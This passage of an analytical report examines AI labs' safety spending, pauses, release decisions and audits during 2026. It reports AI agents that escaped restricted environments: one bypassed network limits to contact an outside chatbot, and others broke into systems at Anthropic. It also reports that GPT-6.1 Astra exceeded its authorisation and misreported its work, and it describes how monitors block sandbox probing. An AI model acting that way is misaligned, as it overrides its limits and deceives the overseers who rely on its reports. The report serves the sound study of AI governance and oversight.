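A temporary loss of reputation would barely affect such a valuation. Peterson calculated what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their earlier valuations, and found that about three-quarters of the value came from cash the companies would earn after the tenth year. If an incident cut a company's revenue by a tenth for ten years without changing profit margins, and its reputation then recovered fully, its value would fall by a tenth of the remaining quarter, or 2.5 per cent. That is about $2 on an $83 share, much less than the $8 between the top and bottom of Anthropic's range.

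### A study that could isolate the effect

Customers' spending would be a better measure. A business can buy several labs' models through one cloud account and move work between those models. A researcher with access to such accounts could track OpenAI's share of each customer's AI spending.

The order of events in July 2026 would help explain any change in OpenAI's market share. The public learned on 16 July that somebody had attacked Hugging Face, on 21 July that OpenAI had played a part in the attack, and on 30 July about the cases at Anthropic. If OpenAI's share fell only after 21 July, customers were reacting to its role in the attack rather than to general worries about AI. If its share recovered after 30 July, some customers may have decided that Anthropic was no safer.

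The researcher would also need a comparison group, because a rival's new model or a price cut could move customers in the same weeks. Hospitals and banks, for example, should react more strongly to a security failure than makers of video games. Suppose OpenAI's share falls from 60 to 54 per cent among hospitals and banks, and from 60 to 58 per cent among games companies. The estimated effect is

(54 − 60) − (58 − 60) = −4 percentage points.

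The two-point fall among games companies estimates the effect of everything that affected both groups. The estimate is credible only if the two groups had moved together before July and no rival made a special offer to hospitals or banks at the same time. If games companies also reacted a little to the attack, as they may have, the true effect is larger. Nine days is too short for a hospital to replace a supplier, so the researcher should also follow contract renewals over the next year, although later incidents at several labs would make that comparison less reliable.

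### Whether rivals gain or lose

When one lab has a safety failure, customers may move to its rivals or lose trust in every lab. In an invented example with three equal labs, $1 billion of safety work lowers one lab's chance of a serious failure by 10 percentage points.

| | Customers lose trust in every lab | Customers switch to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a failure on the lab responsible | −$5 billion | −$12 billion |
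| Effect on each of its two rivals | −$5 billion | +$5 billion |
| Value of the safety work to the lab that pays for it | $500 million | $1.2 billion |
| Value of the safety work to all three labs together | $1.5 billion | $200 million |

If a safety failure at one lab makes customers lose trust in every lab, safety work is worth only half its cost to the lab paying for it. The lab therefore skips the work, even though the three labs together would gain from it. Each lab would benefit from safer rivals, which is a reason to share safety research and agree on common standards.

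If customers switch, the lab does the work, because the work costs less than $1.2 billion. But the lab has a reason to keep its methods secret. Helping a rival make the same improvement would cost it $500 million in expected business. Neither calculation includes outsiders' losses, such as Hugging Face's, so even a lab that fears losing customers may spend too little.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, many AI companies signed a letter asking the US government not to ban models that anyone can download. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Perrigo also reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source tools against cyberattacks.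 A shared fear of regulation suggests that one lab's failure can hurt the others, while the alliance shows that some companies saw an opportunity. Reported revenue rose at OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, so customers did not abandon either lab in large numbers.

New rules could also help the largest labs after a safety failure. Rolfes told the Associated Press that these labs could shut out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and partners. If governments respond to a break-in with safety requirements that only rich labs can afford, a small competitor that did nothing wrong may lose more business than the lab that caused the break-in.

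## Safety spending, pauses and release decisions at AI labs

Ownership, liability and reputation make AI safer only if they change what a lab does when safety requires extra money or time. Outsiders can see some of these choices because labs announce some of their pauses and have begun to publish how much computing capacity they give to safety research.

### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, gives three measurements of the company's own research. One is the share of its *compute* (the amount of work done by its chips) used for safety work. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research directed by AI agents, the share was 12 per cent. Safety work included alignment (making AI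 systems behave as people intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted as capability work any compute that served safety and capability equally. This rule can greatly reduce the share reported as safety work. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute on research. Six go to pure safety work, and ten go to training a model to follow instructions more exactly, which makes it both safer and more useful. The lab would report 6 per cent under Anthropic's rule, but 16 per cent if it counted the shared work as safety.

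The share of compute that a lab reports spending on safety also depends on which compute and which work it counts. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, but Anthropic's figure left out the compute that serves customers and covered much more safety work than monitoring. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example in which a lab uses 64 per cent of its compute to make its models more capable, 4 per cent on other research, and most of the rest on customers. That 4 per cent of all compute is 6 per cent of the lab's research compute. If the lab also counted the programs that check customers' requests for misuse, it could report 8 per cent of all its compute.

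Compute is also a poor measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers uses almost no compute, far less than a colleague training an experimental model might. Safety work could therefore receive 6 per cent of a lab's compute but involve much more than 6 per cent of its researchers.

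Anthropic's sample covered a single week, and a large training run in that week would have lowered the share even if safety researchers had worked as usual. The week ended the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, and before Anthropic announced any break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's response to those break-ins may have raised the share since. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security at the end of August. That is nearly 3 per cent of the roughly 5,300 people it employed a month later.

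According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety work was "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but did not say how much it spent on that work.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team, Superalignment, was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about six unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20 per cent. OpenAI had not published how much compute the team received, so outsiders could not have learned this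 from its accounts.

The promise was less generous than it sounds next to Anthropic's 6 per cent, because OpenAI fixed it as a share of its 2023 compute. A lab that had secured 100 units by 2023 would have to devote 20 units over four years, or five a year. If it was using 1,000 units a year by 2026, those five would be only 0.5 per cent of that year's compute. But the 20 per cent was for one team, and OpenAI's other safety work was additional.

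| | Figure | Share of what | Period | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety research | 6% | Compute for AI research and development | One week in July 2026 | Company's own measurement |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Promise, reportedly broken |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its models | About 20% extra | Compute for running the models it monitors | August 2026 | Company's own estimate |

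The last row comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring adds about 20% to the chip time a monitored task needs. This is a real safety expense, but nobody can calculate its share of the company's total without knowing how much of its work OpenAI monitors.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published comparable figures. Anthropic suggested that other labs publish theirs regularly, but acknowledged that there is no standard method.

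### Five decisions to stop or wait

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses and delays.

| Date | Lab | What it stopped or postponed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities |
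| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and high-risk training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| About 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An AI agent had reached the internet from a closed environment |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authority |
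| 30 November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model, from November to January | Higher safety standards, with no incident behind the decision |

OpenAI explained its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The training it paused was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had promised to step in when its models' abilities began to outpace its safety work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

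After the attack, in addition to the two-week pause, OpenAI halted research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then built a more restricted way to run code and reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for a more secure environment. OpenAI said that the work had caused significant costs and delays to its research, but gave no amount. It also now expects staff to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its monitoring system is false.

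OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Outsiders don't know when it would have released the model without the pause.

In September, OpenAI went further and abandoned the training of a model after an AI agent in the training run bypassed network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It also paused work on its other most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, has a section on resuming frontier training, which suggests the pause was ending about four weeks after it began.

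OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to the user. OpenAI had released a different model on 22 September, and by late October thezvi was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may therefore have skipped one version without losing much time.

Anthropic's August measures were narrower than OpenAI's. The Russian-language article *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) reports that most training had resumed by the end of the month, while some high-risk environments stayed closed until people had checked them or Anthropic had updated an automatic monitor. If the monitor detects a model probing its surroundings or trying to reach the internet without permission, it blocks the action, ends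 the task and alerts a person. Anthropic blamed the break-ins on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once had a stricter rule, promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause rather than train or release more dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level.

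Anthropic had loosened parts of this policy before 2026. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes one case. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define level 4, including the test results that would serve as warning signs, before reaching level 3. In May 2025, it released Claude 4 Opus under level 3 precautions, but had published only general thresholds for level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The change was documented, but the main version history did not mention that Anthropic had removed the promise.

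In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and gave up its promise to pause. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

A serious argument supports this change. Suppose the first lab to build a certain model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it is careful and a 3 per cent chance if it is careless. If the careful lab pauses and a careless rival overtakes it, the risk to the public triples. But every lab can regard itself as the careful one, and if they all reason this way, no lab pauses. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has broken the new rule.

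Anthropic's public statements on slowing down followed the same logic. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in June 2026 the company said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI companies would safely set their own pace, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred that labs rely on independent evaluators. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. According to the newsletter thezvi, the October prospectus meant that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did.

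A month later, Anthropic did slow down on its own. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

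Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. The decision is compatible with the February policy if Anthropic believed it had a lead it could give up. In late October, thezvi thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available.

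However, the delay may postpone new abilities by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if a lab delays training while its researchers keep improving their methods, the next model benefits from all the accumulated improvements. For example, if those six weeks produce a method that cuts a 12-week training run to nine weeks, the model is ready only three weeks late. The 14-day wait addresses a small part of this problem by slowing the research.

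### How outsiders rate the labs' safety frameworks

Anthropic now relies on risk reports, so their quality matters more. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on the dangers of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim about the risk. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. These objections show that Anthropic's evidence provided little information about the overall risk, not that the model was dangerous.

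Comparisons between labs have also been unflattering. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety overall, the best grade of the seven companies it assessed. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The grades predate the 2026 changes, and the institute has strong views on AI, but METR's more technical review supports a broadly similar conclusion.

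Neither organisation can stop a release. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the labs were not asking the centre for more oversight and were instead writing their own auditing standards. A lab that chooses both the standard and the auditor can avoid awkward questions, as a firm could by choosing a lenient accountant.

### Why the labs may have paused

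Any firm would take many of these measures to protect itself. An AI agent that can break out of a test network can also damage the lab's own systems or expose its secrets, so OpenAI's owners would have wanted the leaks fixed even if they cared nothing about Hugging Face. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra likewise served customers as well as outsiders, because a business does not want to buy an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a misleading account of what it did.

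The timing of the August pause makes it less likely that OpenAI's unusual ownership or its engineers caused it. Months before the attack, if the New York Times report is right, executives put release dates ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring. The same nonprofit controlled OpenAI then, and its engineers had already spoken up. By August, an outside company had been harmed and the public knew who was responsible. This suggests that fear of reputational damage or legal claims mattered more, although the attack also gave executives much better evidence of the danger than a warning could.

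OpenAI's stated policy also offers a legal explanation. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities, requires safeguards during development, not just at release, for a model that reaches the critical level. California's SB 53 requires the largest labs to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a fine is trivial for OpenAI, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety policy would not be. The law also gives labs a reason to promise less, since they would then have less to comply with. There is no evidence that this was why Anthropic weakened its policy nearly two months after SB 53 took effect.

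Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and he described the delays as costly. The shareholders who might have objected could not outvote the founders. But some of the work also protects shareholders, and a purely commercial company might do it too. Anthropic built restricted computing clusters to stop thieves from copying its models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws.

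The sale of shares is another possible motive. Anthropic called for the option of a pause in June, just after filing confidentially for its listing, and Fudan University notes that observers linked the call to the company's valuation. This motive doesn't explain the November delay well, because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it already had the investors' money. By then its valuation had fallen to about $1.3 trillion, during a wider fall in AI shares. The timing is consistent with the suspicion that directors approve delays more easily once a financing round is over, but one delay can't establish that, and the announcement doesn't reveal when Anthropic decided on it.

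Employees had also been pressing for caution. Hundreds at Anthropic had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Jacob Coxon had resigned with a public warning in September. No public record links either event to the delay.

A pause may also cost less than it seems. In Dean and Larsen's example, a lab that slows down cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent, while the share used by customers rises to 51 per cent. A lab with more customers than it can serve could sell much of the freed capacity. Its losses would come later, if a rival released a better model first.

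### What an auditor would have to see

Public statements can't show which of these motives led a lab to pause, because a lab that paused out of fear of lawsuits would also say it paused for safety. Internal documents written before the decision could show the motive.

| Possible cause | What an auditor should look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint by owners or directors | Minutes in which the board accepts a forecast loss to protect outsiders | Executives decided and informed the board afterwards |
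| Pressure from engineers | Dated requests for a pause, and worries about resignations | Executives had rejected the same requests until an incident became public |
| Liability | Legal advice on possible claims, and letters from regulators or insurers | The pause also covered work that created no legal risk |
| Reputation | Forecasts of lost customers, and drafts of the announcement written before any safety plan | The lab paused before anyone outside could have learned of the problem |
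| Ordinary security | A list of repairs whose completion decided when work resumed | The lab kept waiting after it had finished the repairs |

A delay can have several causes at once, so the auditor would also need to know how much the lab expected it to cost and save. If executives expected a delay to cost $50 million and prevent $500 million in lost sales, their decision is weak evidence that they were concerned about outsiders. It is strong evidence if they expected to lose $500 million and save only $50 million.

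An auditor must also check that the pause took place. According to Lifland, this means confirming that the compute the auditor can see was used as the lab claims, and that the lab has no other compute. A lab could stop training in one data centre and continue in another, or rent chips from someone else. Dean and Larsen therefore want labs to log every job, including its chip hours, the person responsible, and the code and data used. Perhaps every two weeks, the lab would publish a summary and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability research.

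Even with complete logs, a lab can mislabel its work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. This makes a slowdown harder to fake but undercounts safety work, as Anthropic's own rule does.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on such labels. In November 2026, it published the *perplexity* of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower score is better. Altman hoped that labs could agree on common limits. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure covers only the early stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar scores because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from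 later stages, which a limit on perplexity alone would have missed.

Labs can grant the necessary access. According to Globaia, METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, where it saw internal data and scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. That study measured the speed of research, whereas an inquiry into the pauses would need similar access to board minutes and legal advice, which companies guard more closely than test scores.

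The accuracy an auditor needs depends on the claim. Dean and Larsen think that extra checks could keep the error in a lab's compute figures to about 6 per cent, even if the lab tries to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm that a lab has cut capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, but not that safety's share has risen from 6 to 8 per cent.
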